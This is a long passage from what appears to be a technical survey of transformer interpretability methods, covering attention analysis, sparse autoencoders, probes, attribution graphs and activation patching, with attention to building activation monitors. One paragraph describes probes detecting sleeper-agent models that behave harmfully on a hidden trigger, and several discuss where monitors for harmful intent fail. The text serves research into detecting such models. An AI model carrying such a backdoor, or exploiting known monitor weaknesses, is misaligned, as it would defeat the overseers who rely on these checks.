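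"Attention is not Explanation" tested mostly LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text word by word, with one attention layer on top. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure of importance was about 0.37, where 1 means complete agreement. On a set of newsgroup posts, it was around 0.1. The paper also searched for alternative weights that left the output unchanged. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with either set.

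Attention did better in a simpler network that processes each word separately before averaging, with a correlation of about 0.65 on film reviews. This is probably because an LSTM's vector at "was" also contains information about nearby words such as "waste", so high weight on a position need not mean that the word there mattered. The same problem arises in any transformer after its first attention layer.

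In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected mainly to the second condition. A model may allow several explanations of the same output, so finding an alternative does not refute the original. They also thought Jain and Wallace's search was too easy, because it changed the weights by hand, separately for each text, without finding a model that would produce them. An average film review has 179 tokens, and many different weightings of those tokens give the same yes-or-no answer.

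Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention. On two news datasets, giving every word equal weight reduced the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01, so these datasets cannot show whether attention weights reflect which words matter. On the others, they trained a network that processes each word in isolation and combines the words using weights supplied from outside. If the LSTM's attention weights reflect which words matter, they should help this network too. The adversarial weights in the last row come from models trained to make similar predictions with different attention.

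| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews (SST) | Long film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| LSTM's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's attention weights beat equal weights on every task, and the adversarial weights did much worse than the LSTM's on three of the four. So the LSTM's weights contain information about which words matter. But weights that help a second network classify texts do not prove what the first network relied on. Wiegreffe and Pinter also accepted the weak correlations as convincing.

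Neither paper tested transformers, and later researchers increasingly altered the model to see what changed. Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace this shift in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. They distinguish plausibility, whether an explanation makes sense to people, from faithfulness, whether it matches what the model computes. Removing a head can show that a plausible attention map is unfaithful. They cite a 2019 study that ablated each of BERT's 144 heads and found that most contributed little. Ablating heads one at a time can understate their importance, because if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect but removing both may have a large one.

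### Following attention through the layers

By the upper layers, each position's stream mixes information from many tokens, so attending to a position is no longer the same as attending to the word there. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. Both average the weights over heads and add the residual connection, which carries each position's own information forward:

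A = ½ W_att + ½ I

W_att is the matrix of attention weights, and I is the identity matrix. Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the first layer to the last. It treats each entry as the share of information passed along a link, so the strength of a path is the product of its links. Attention flow treats each entry as the capacity of a pipe and computes the maximum flow from an input token to the chosen position, so the narrowest link limits a path.

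"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tests attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer encoder trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. For comparison, the paper measures how much the prediction changes when each input word in turn is replaced with an unknown-word marker. In the last layer, the rank correlation with this measure was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The advantage over raw attention nearly vanished on a small BERT model for sentiment, where the comparison was with input gradients and the correlations were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, in the same order.

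Rollout ignores vector lengths and assumes that the residual connection always carries half the information. Ferrando and colleagues report criticism of these simple assumptions and note that researchers seldom use flow because it is slow to compute. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the input length multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

In a decoder, both methods also favour early tokens. With three tokens and heads that give equal weight to every permitted position, the rows of A are (1, 0, 0), (¼, ¾, 0) and (⅙, ⅙, ⅔). After two layers, rollout at the third position assigns 0.32 to the first token and 0.24 to the second. After twelve layers, the first token has 0.94, although no head gave it more weight than any other permitted position. The causal mask lets the first position draw only on itself, so it keeps any share it receives. Abnar and Zuidema, who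 tested only encoders, advised correcting for the number of positions that each token can attend to.

*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) extends attention flow to decoders and encoder-decoder models. It requires that every input token get the same score when all attention weights are equal. With at least two layers and a capacity of c on every link, the token at position m can send a flow of (n − m)c towards the prediction of token n, so dividing by n − m would meet the requirement. However, the paper gives the divisor as 1 + (O − (n − m)) − m, where O is the number of tokens. This simplifies to 1 + O − n, which is the same for every m and so cannot correct differences between tokens. Testing the code on equal weights before using the method would reveal this error.

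### Why a head attends to a token

Rollout and flow take the attention weights as given. Recent work tries to explain the weights themselves, using features, which are directions in the stream that correspond to recognisable properties. If the stream at position i is a sum of feature vectors u_a and the stream at position j is a sum of feature vectors w_b, the score splits into one term for each pair:

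scoreᵢⱼ = Σ_a Σ_b u_a W_QK w_bᵀ / √d_head

For the induction head, the large term should pair "this token is D" on the query side with "the token before this one was D" on the key side. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through such interactions. It adds the results to attribution graphs, diagrams of how features inside a model lead to its output.

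The number of terms grows quickly. With 50 active features at each position, a single score has 2,500 terms. The sum also explains only the score. The weight also depends on the scores of all other positions, so if a pair of features adds 2 to every position's score, the weights stay the same.

Other methods look for the few directions that matter to a given head. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) identifies low-dimensional features that earlier components write into a token's stream and that cause a head to attend to that token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (ICML 2026) divides the space shared by queries and keys into a few readable parts. In large language models, it found parts for semantic categories and for binding, which links items that belong together.

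### Dictionaries for attention outputs

Sparse autoencoders rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers can train them on the output of an attention layer. Each dictionary feature f has a detection vector e_f and an offset b_f. Because the attention output is a sum over heads h and source tokens j, the feature's activation splits in the same way:

activation_f = ReLU( Σ_h Σⱼ aᵢⱼʰ ( xⱼ W_OVʰ ) · e_f + b_f )

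Each term is one head's contribution from one token. Suppose one head contributes 2 from the word "not", another contributes 1.5 from the same word, and the offset is −3. The feature's activation is then 0.5. Neither head alone would have activated the feature, so someone reading the heads one at a time could miss it.

A multitoken transcoder is a dictionary of features that takes in the residual stream at all positions and learns to reproduce the attention layer's output. Each feature has its own attention pattern, which combines the patterns of several heads, so the unit of analysis is the feature instead of the head. Heads are also weak units because a head can behave differently on general text than on the dataset a researcher used to label it. Another option is to change the model itself. Barez and colleagues list attention-sparse training among the methods that aim to make models interpretable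 by design.

### What the cache stores

In GPT-2 small, the keys and values in the cache come to 12 layers × 12 heads × 2 × 64 = 18,432 numbers per token. Information in the stream at an early position can affect later tokens only through these numbers, so a probe on the cache tests more directly than a probe on the stream whether the information is available to later tokens, though not whether any head will retrieve it.

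Software often applies the rotary position embedding before storing a key. The same content then has a different key at each position, so a probe trained on keys from short prompts may fail on long ones. Values do not have this problem. The cache is also more practical to read than attention weights, because many fast implementations never store the weights, and storing them takes memory that grows with the square of the prompt's length.

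### What newer designs change

Suppose a model with grouped-query attention has a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, and its 32 heads of width 128 share 8 sets of keys and values. Each layer then caches 1,024 value entries per token, so the value projection must discard at least three quarters of the stream's dimensions. Each head still has its own attention weights and output, because it has its own query matrix and output projection. But four heads share each cached value vector and use it in different ways, so a probe on that vector does not isolate what any one head uses.

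With a compressed cache such as DeepSeek-V3's, one can still compute every head's keys and values from the stored joint vector and read each head as before. But the vector itself mixes the information used for matching with the information used for copying.

A layer with a sliding window attends only to recent tokens. Its attention weights can still be read, but a weight of zero on a distant token does not rule out influence from that token. If each layer can reach 1,000 tokens back, information can travel 3,000 tokens in three layers, and no single attention map shows the whole path. In a long text, the first token also drops out of the window, so heads can no longer use it as an attention sink.

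Linear attention changes the most. In its simplest form, a head drops the softmax and keeps a running matrix S instead of a cache:

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + kᵢᵀ vᵢ,  outputᵢ = qᵢ Sᵢ = Σⱼ≤ᵢ ( qᵢ · kⱼ ) vⱼ

The products qᵢ · kⱼ act as attention weights, but they can be negative and need not sum to one, so they are not shares. The model keeps only S, so computing these products requires recording the keys separately. With keys and values of width 64, S has 4,096 numbers however long the text is, as many as an ordinary head caches for 32 tokens. At most 64 keys can be at right angles to one another, so in longer texts the stored tokens begin to interfere. Many versions also decay or overwrite old entries, so a token's effective weight depends on what came after it. In these layers, the head's output and the matrix S are easier to read than a map of weights.

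## Reading feed-forward layers: neurons, outputs and learned dictionaries

The feed-forward layer transforms the information attention has brought to each position, and it holds most of a block's weights. In the classic design, its two matrices have 8d² entries for a stream of width d, while the four attention matrices have 4d². Researchers can record the layer's neurons, record its output, or train a dictionary of features to describe its activity. Neurons and outputs are exact, but their individual values are hard to interpret. Dictionaries were developed to provide more readable units, but they leave out part of the activation.

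### Neurons as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treat each neuron as an entry in a memory. Its input weights are the key that the layer matches against the stream, and its output weights are the value that the layer adds. With kᵣ and vᵣ for the key and value of neuron r, and m for the layer's input, the layer computes

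plain: FeedForward(m) = Σᵣ g( m · kᵣ ) vᵣ

gated: FeedForward(m) = Σᵣ g( m · uᵣ ) ( m · kᵣ ) vᵣ

The gated version also takes the dot product of the input m with a second vector, uᵣ, and multiplies g(m · uᵣ) by m · kᵣ to get the neuron's activation. Because m · kᵣ doesn't pass through g, the activation can be strongly negative. If g(m · uᵣ) is 2, the neuron adds 6vᵣ when m · kᵣ is 3 and subtracts 6vᵣ when it is −3. Someone who inspects only positive activations misses the cases where the neuron subtracts vᵣ.

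To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They ran the model on every sentence in its training data, cutting the sentence off after the first word, then after the second, and so on. Graduate students then examined the 25 fragments that activated each neuron most and noted any pattern that appeared in at least three of those fragments.

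The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6 per neuron. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 onwards, most concerned meaning. For example, one neuron in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the model's output matrix, as the logit lens does with a stream vector, and checked whether the top word was the one that followed the neuron's strongest example. The two words almost never matched in the first ten layers. In later layers the match rate rose to 3.5 per cent, far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance but still low. A late neuron's weights alone are therefore sometimes enough to tell what it does, but usually not. Methods for editing a model's stored facts build on this account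 of the layer.

### Why single neurons make poor monitors

Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The average of 3.6 patterns per neuron is some evidence of this, although some of those patterns were related. For example, one neuron responded to both the word "press" and news in general.

The strongest examples probably understate the variety of inputs that activate a neuron. Between 10 and 50 per cent of the neurons in a layer were active on a typical input, and the training data had over 100 million tokens. A neuron active on 10 per cent of those tokens has more than 10 million positive activations. The students saw 25 of these, but a monitor has to deal with all of them.

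The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A model can represent more features than it has neurons if it assigns them directions that overlap slightly. Suppose a layer has two neurons, n₁ and n₂, but has to represent three topics. Biology activates the neurons as (1, 0), cookery as (0, 1) and chemistry as (1, 1). A monitor for biology that uses only n₁ will also raise an alarm for every text about chemistry. Three new features separate the topics:

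biology = ReLU( n₁ − n₂ )

cookery = ReLU( n₂ − n₁ )

chemistry = ReLU( n₁ + n₂ − 1 )

Each feature is 1 for its own topic and 0 for the other two. But if a text about biology and cookery activates the neurons as (1, 1), the features will label it chemistry. This way of separating features works only if few of them are active at once, so dictionary methods look for sparse descriptions.

### Reading the layer's output

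A probe on the layer's output can use the combined effect of all neurons, which can differ from what any one neuron contributes. Geva and colleagues found that in at least 68 per cent of their examples, the output's top word was not the top word of any single neuron's value.

Reading the feed-forward output also shows what the layer has removed from the residual stream. In the two-dimensional example, a probe on the block output could not recover the information attention had added, because the feed-forward layer's −2 had erased it. A probe on the feed-forward output could still recover it, because that −2 depends on the information.

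However, converting the output into words can mislead. When a feed-forward layer changed the stream's top word, the new word was rarely the one ranked highest in the layer's own output. Suppose three words have logits of 5, 4.8 and 0 in the stream, and the layer adds −2, 0 and 1. The totals are 3, 4.8 and 1, so the second word is now on top, although the layer added the most to the third. Geva and colleagues suggest that feed-forward layers may often work this way, by demoting the current top word.

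### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary from recorded activations. Given an activation x, it first computes how active each feature is, then rebuilds x from the features:

a = ReLU( x W_enc + b_enc )

x̂ = a W_dec + b_dec

Each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature. During training, the SAE minimises

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_f |a_f|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises feature activity, so the SAE learns to use few features at a time. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Some versions replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k most active features. According to Zhang and colleagues, a dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. A person or a language model labels each feature by looking for what the texts that activate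 it have in common.

A transcoder has the same structure but takes the feed-forward layer's input and learns to reproduce its output:

a = ReLU( m W_enc + b_enc )

FeedForward(m) ≈ a W_dec + b_dec

An SAE trained on the layer's output describes what the layer added, while a transcoder also describes which inputs lead to each part of that output. Transcoder features have keys and values, as neurons do, but few are active at once. The dot product of an earlier feature's value and a later feature's key measures how strongly the first activates the second through the residual connection.

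SAEs can be trained at nearly any site, and the block equations determine what each dictionary can contain. A dictionary trained on the residual stream can include anything that earlier layers have added, but it does not show which layer added it. One trained on the attention output covers what the heads brought to a position. One trained on a feed-forward output covers only what that layer computed. If an earlier layer has already encoded that a request is dangerous and this layer adds nothing to that information, a danger feature need not be active. A monitor meant to detect a concept regardless of where it arose therefore needs a dictionary on the stream or on several feed-forward layers.

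### Are dictionary features more readable than neurons?

Researchers usually test dictionaries without testing the original neurons in the same way. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. The table shows their results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The SAE was trained on the feed-forward output. The second column includes only the ten most active neurons for each token, and the last column shows results for a layer with random weights.

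| Measure | All neurons | Top 10 neurons | SAE | Transcoder | Random layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance kept | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| How well a written description predicts activity | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy of probes on a few features | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Interpretable to a human, out of 50 | 14 | 18 | 15 | 27 | not tested |

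The SAE's advantage over the neurons is small and well within the margins of error. The transcoder had more interpretable features, but most of the extra ones responded to surface patterns such as particular words. Only one person, a member of the research team, judged the features.

The description test barely separates trained neurons, which scored 0.71, from the random layer, which scored 0.68. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, SAEs trained on random models also scored about as well as those trained on real ones. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the feature.

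The dictionaries in this comparison were also small, with 16,384 features, 1.8 times the number of neurons and 7 times the width of the residual stream. Larger dictionaries might separate concepts better, although Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding features alone did not reliably help.

They also checked whether the transcoder had found the same directions as the neurons. For 66 per cent of its features, no neuron's value had a cosine similarity above 0.3 with the feature, where 1 means the same direction. Ye and colleagues suggest that the transcoder may have split neurons into simpler parts, or may have learned features that the layer doesn't use.

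Superposition alone could produce such low similarities. If a feature's direction combines n neuron values equally, and those values are at right angles to one another, its similarity to each is 1/√n. A real feature spread over 12 neurons would have a similarity of 0.29 to each and count as unmatched. Comparing directions cannot distinguish such a feature from an invented one, so telling them apart would require intervening on the feature.

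### Dictionary features against plain probes

If a dictionary separates the model's concepts, a probe on a few of its features might need less data or generalise better than a probe on raw activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, with SAEs for Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations.

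With so many methods, some SAE probe would beat the others on the test data by luck. The researchers therefore chose the best method for each task on separate validation data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. With plentiful, balanced training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes among the candidates slightly lowered the average test score.

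Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAE probes with as few as two training examples, with one class as rare as 5 per cent, and with up to half of the labels flipped. The probes still brought no meaningful improvement on average in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for instance in language, they often did worse than logistic regression.

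The feature labels did help explain one failure. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight features, including one for objects related to scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature that a language model ranked as most relevant raised the AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024. But simple methods without SAEs provided most of the other benefits the researchers had initially seen, such as finding mislabelled data and spurious correlations.

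At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that SAEs also did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data. The team then made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

Sam Marks, who had used SAE features to remove a bias from a classifier, objected to this conclusion, arguing that even a perfect dictionary might not improve such probes. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few human-readable concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but the large one suggested that either the SAEs had missed the concept of harmful intent or the model had no such concept. Another commenter noted that an SAE loses information, so a probe on its features starts at a disadvantage. They suggested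 testing whether SAE features predict the model's own behaviour, such as refusing a request.

Marks sees more promise in cases where suitable labelled data is hard to obtain. His example was a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies but relied partly on gender. A person could identify the gender features from their descriptions and remove them, without any data that separated gender from profession. He conceded that deleting gendered words also worked well, which made the result less impressive. Ye and colleagues ran a benchmark of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B, where the SAE scored 0.22 and the raw neurons 0.05, but they found such scores highly unstable.

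For a monitor with labelled examples, this evidence favours a plain probe, which also takes less compute. Dictionaries are still useful for suggesting what to look for. The follow-up post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* still describes work on better SAEs as reasonable, but distinguishes this from believing that current SAEs are good.

### Attribution graphs

In an attribution graph for a prompt, each node is a feature at some layer and position, and each link shows how much one feature contributed to another. Ordinary transcoders make these graphs repetitive, because a feature that persists through ten layers may appear as ten separate nodes. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this by letting a feature contribute to the output of its own feed-forward layer and all later ones:

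FeedForward_t ≈ Σ_{ℓ ≤ t} a_ℓ W_dec^{ℓ→t} + b_t

Here a_ℓ contains the feature activations at layer ℓ, and W_dec^{ℓ→t} holds the vectors that those features add at layer t. To calculate the links, one fixes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The remaining paths between features are linear, so the effect of one unit of a source feature at layer ℓ on a target feature at layer t is

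effect = Σ_{ℓ ≤ s < t} f_s J_s e

The source feature adds the vector f_s at layer s, the matrix J_s carries this vector through the attention heads and residual connections to the target's layer, and e is the target's key.

Fixing the attention weights leaves out part of the explanation. Suppose a source feature has an activation of 3 and would raise the target by 2 per unit of activation if its vector arrived in full. The only path runs through a head that gives the source's position a weight of 0.5 and copies the vector unchanged, so the contribution is 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3. Suppose also that the head would have given that position a weight of only 0.1 without the source feature. The graph correctly shows what the head copied, but it has no link showing that the feature raised the weight from 0.1 to 0.5. Removing the feature from the real model would also change how much the head copies from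 every other position.

For an induction head, the graph would leave out the match with the preceding token. Kamath and colleagues' feature-pair method addresses this gap.

### Tracing a probe back to its features

Attribution graphs usually explain why a model produced a particular next token. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) instead used them to explain the score of a linear probe. This lets researchers study a concept that the model represents but does not express, as when it processes a quoted insult and continues with a neutral word.

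Researchers trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. For each prompt, they built one graph for the probe score and another for the next token. They then separately removed the features found in only one graph and those found in both. The table gives the average probe score after each removal and the share of prompts on which the next token changed.

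| Features removed | Toxicity | Sentiment | Reasoning | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 28.3 | −21.4 | 41.9 |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 (0%) | −12.1 (0%) | −16.4 (0%) | 29.8 (25%) |
| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 (100%) | 28.7 (100%) | −20.9 (92%) | 41.8 (100%) |
| In both graphs | 36.5 (38%) | 0.6 (30%) | −11.2 (17%) | 2.9 (67%) |

Palit and colleagues conclude that the model represents concepts and chooses words through separate mechanisms. The middle rows support this, but the last row shows a large overlap. For every concept except sentiment, removing the shared features changed the probe score more than removing those specific to the probe. The experiment also didn't compare these results with removing the same number of random features. Each token-only set had roughly 300 to 540 features, selected because they supported the chosen token, so removing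 them would unsurprisingly change that choice.

The truthfulness result did not hold for Llama-3.2-1B, where removing the probe's own features did not change its score. The probe was right only 55 per cent of the time on this model, so there was little performance to explain.

The graphs are more useful for checking what a probe has learned. Much of the toxicity score came from two features in the first layer, one for insults about people's intelligence and one for expletives and slurs. Palit and colleagues had trained this probe on pairs of toxic and cleaned-up sentences so that it would detect harmful intent rather than topic. But such pairs differ in their offensive words too, and the probe seems to have relied on these. The most informative sentiment feature was about equally active on positive and negative reviews. One feature appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and no simple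 factual ones, but it responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual". Measuring accuracy on similar test data would not reveal these shortcuts.

The study also reports that a graph's shape predicts the accuracy of the probe at that layer, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This figure may be too high because the training data excluded graphs from the layer being tested but could include graphs for the same concept from neighbouring layers. From about layer 8 to 12 onwards, neighbouring graphs shared around 90 per cent of their features.

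### Mixture-of-experts layers

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router selects a few of many small feed-forward networks, the experts, for each token. It typically multiplies the stream by a matrix to get one score per expert, and the layer computes

FeedForward(m) = Σ_{e chosen} p_e(m) Expert_e(m)

where p_e is a weight derived from the router's score. When the router does not select a neuron's expert, recording software may store a zero for that neuron, but this zero doesn't mean that the neuron's pattern was absent. If a layer selects 2 of 64 experts and uses them equally often, each neuron has an activation on about 3 per cent of tokens, so collecting the same number of examples takes 32 times as much text as in an ordinary layer.

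The layer's output exists for every token and has the usual width, so probes and SAEs work there without changes. A transcoder's task is harder because it has to approximate the router as well as the experts.

Probes can also read the routing choice, which takes little storage, using either the chosen experts or the router's full list of scores. There are 2,016 ways to choose 2 experts from 64, so one layer's choice carries at most 11 bits of information about a token. Experts may not correspond to topics either, since developers often train the router to spread tokens evenly among them. The full scores contain more information, but they are linear functions of the router's input, so a linear probe on that input can use everything a linear probe on the scores can.

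Routing also complicates attribution graphs. A small change in the residual stream can make the router select a different expert, with different neurons. A graph that holds the routing fixed shows what the selected experts contributed but not which features caused the router to select them.

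## Testing whether the model uses what a site contains

A probe can decode a property that does not affect the model's output, as the two-dimensional example showed. An early layer may compute something that no later layer uses, and the residual stream still carries it forward.

A monitor may work even if the model doesn't use the information the monitor reads. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes on sleeper agents, models trained to behave harmfully only when a trigger appears. Researchers fitted the probes on generic prompts, such as a question about whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. The probes separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. But a developer who wants to change the behaviour, or to claim that the probe has found its cause, has to intervene in the model.

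### Control tasks

Before testing the model, it is worth testing the probe. With enough parameters, a probe can memorise labels or compute the property itself from unrelated signals. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect this. They assign random labels, train the same kind of probe on them, and compute

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In their control task for language, each word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. Suppose a linear probe and a larger non-linear one both identify parts of speech with 95 per cent accuracy. On the control task, the linear probe reaches 60 per cent and the larger one 92 per cent, so their selectivities are 35 and 3 points. The larger probe could have memorised most of its answers, so its 95 per cent accuracy is weak evidence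 about what the activations contain.

Barez and colleagues recommend the simplest probe that works. They cite a finding that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even a randomly initialised network appear to implement any algorithm the researcher chooses. High selectivity is evidence against memorisation, but it shows only that the information is present.

### Amnesic probing

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2021, removes the property from the activation and measures how much worse the model does. If w is the probe's weight vector and h the activation, the new activation is

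h̃ = h − ( h · w / ‖w‖² ) w

With h = (2, 1) and w = (3, 4), the dot product is 10 and the squared length of w is 25. The method subtracts (10/25) × w = (1.2, 1.6) from h and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to w. The old probe now gives every input the same score. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so researchers repeat the removal until linear probes fail.

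If performance drops, the model probably used the property, provided the removal erased nothing else. Directions overlap, so erasing gender may also erase part of what the activation encodes about professions. Removing the same number of random directions gives a baseline for this damage. If performance does not change, the model may still use the property, because it may have a second copy at another position or in a form that linear probes miss.

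The formula also sets every input's reading along w to zero, which may not be a neutral value. If the readings normally lie between 9 and 11, later layers have never received a zero. Setting them all to 10 would also remove the differences between inputs, but it would keep the activation closer to its usual range.

Instead of erasing the property, one can swap it between two prompts, one of which has the property (activation h₁) and one of which lacks it (h₂):

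h̃ = h₂ + ( (h₁ − h₂) · w / ‖w‖² ) w

If the output for the second prompt moves towards the output for the first, the model responds to this direction. But the swap can create an effect that does not occur in normal use. For example, a stream might have two coordinates. The first coordinate is 1 on the first prompt and −1 on the second, but has no effect on later layers. The second coordinate affects the output, but is 0 on both prompts. Swapping along w = (1, 1) changes the second prompt's stream from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This changes the output by activating the second coordinate, although the model uses neither coordinate to distinguish the prompts. Barez and colleagues warn that interventions can act through such unintended pathways. Swapping each coordinate separately would reveal the problem here, because neither swap changes the output.

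### Ablation and patching, step by step

Causal tests don't need a probe. They can start from a behaviour and search for the components behind it.

1. Write pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens that differ only in the property of interest. The clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The corrupted prompt has "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, which changes the likely next word from "Mary" to "John" but keeps the topic, grammar and length.
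2. Choose an output measure. A common one is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It cancels anything that raises both names equally, such as a general expectation that a name comes next.
3. Run both prompts and record the activations. Then patch clean activations into the corrupted run one at a time, or ablate components in the clean run.
4. Normalise the effect, so that results for different prompts are comparable.
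5. Repeat with smaller units, from layers to heads and neurons, and then to the paths between them.

For patching, the normalised effect is the recovered share:

recovered share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the corrupted one and 2.0 after patching, the share is (2 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6. The share can fall below 0 or above 1. With the same clean and corrupted values, a patched difference of 5.0 gives 1.2, and one of −2.0 gives −0.2.

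When the effect of patching is measured as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, pairs with a small gap can distort the average. Suppose patching changes the logit difference by 3.0 on a pair with a gap of 5.0, and by 0.3 on a pair with a gap of 0.1. The shares are 0.6 and 3, so their mean is 1.8. Dividing the total change by the total gap gives a more sensible 0.65.

GPT-2 small has 12 blocks and the clean prompt has 14 tokens, so there are 168 stream vectors to patch. A jump in the recovered share from one block to the next suggests which attention or feed-forward output to test next. The model has 144 heads but 36,864 neurons, so researchers usually test neurons only in layers that mattered in the earlier steps.

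Path patching tests a single connection. Each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so a researcher can replace one earlier component's term in the input of one later component and leave that term unchanged everywhere else. Testing every connection this way takes one run each. A gradient method estimates all of them from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = gradient · (clean activation − corrupted activation)

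The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly. If a patch would raise a ReLU neuron's input from −1 to 3, the estimated effect through that neuron is zero because the gradient at −1 is zero, even though the patch would raise the neuron's activation from 0 to 3.

The components and connections that remain form a circuit. The circuit is necessary if ablating it removes the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives ablating everything else. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing both results with those for random, equally large sets of components. They report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour.

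### Choices that change the result

The replacement value determines what an ablation removes. Suppose a head adds between 9 and 11 to some coordinate, depending on the prompt. Setting its output to zero removes both the variation and a constant of about 10 that later layers may rely on. Setting it to the average removes only the variation. Kadem and Zheng note that averages are less likely than zeros to produce activations that never occur in normal operation. A value taken from another prompt does occur in normal operation, but it replaces the original information with that prompt's information. Some methods add random noise instead, including causal tracing, which searches for where facts are stored.

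The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Noising inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary, while denoising inserts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient. The two can give opposite results for the same component, as the table shows for a model in which components A and B produce the answer.

| Test on A alone | Answer requires both A and B | Either A or B is enough |
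|---|---|---|
| Noising A | Answer lost | Answer kept |
| Denoising A | Nothing recovered | Answer recovered |

Someone who used only noising would wrongly conclude that A doesn't matter in the right-hand column, and someone who used only denoising would make the same mistake in the middle column. Testing A and B together gives the right answer in both cases, but there are far too many possible groups to test them all, since GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads even before counting larger groups.

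### The indirect-object circuit

In the best-known application of these methods, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model has to name the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. It can do this by finding the two names, ruling out the one that occurs twice, and copying the other.

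Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards with path patching. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect those heads' queries, and so on towards the input. The corrupted prompts kept the same sentence templates but used three unrelated names, which removed the information about who was mentioned twice. The circuit they found has 26 heads of seven types.

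| Type | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about each token to the next position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that information to signal the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Bring the signal to the final "to" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
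| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The S in S-inhibition stands for the subject, here John. These heads affect the answer mainly by changing the name movers' queries (Q-composition). Path patching detects this because it tests the connection between the two types of head.

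Patching only whole layers can hide the effects of individual heads. For example, block 10 (the blocks are numbered 0 to 11) contains both a name mover and a negative name mover. Patching the block's entire attention output changes both at once, and their effects partly cancel.

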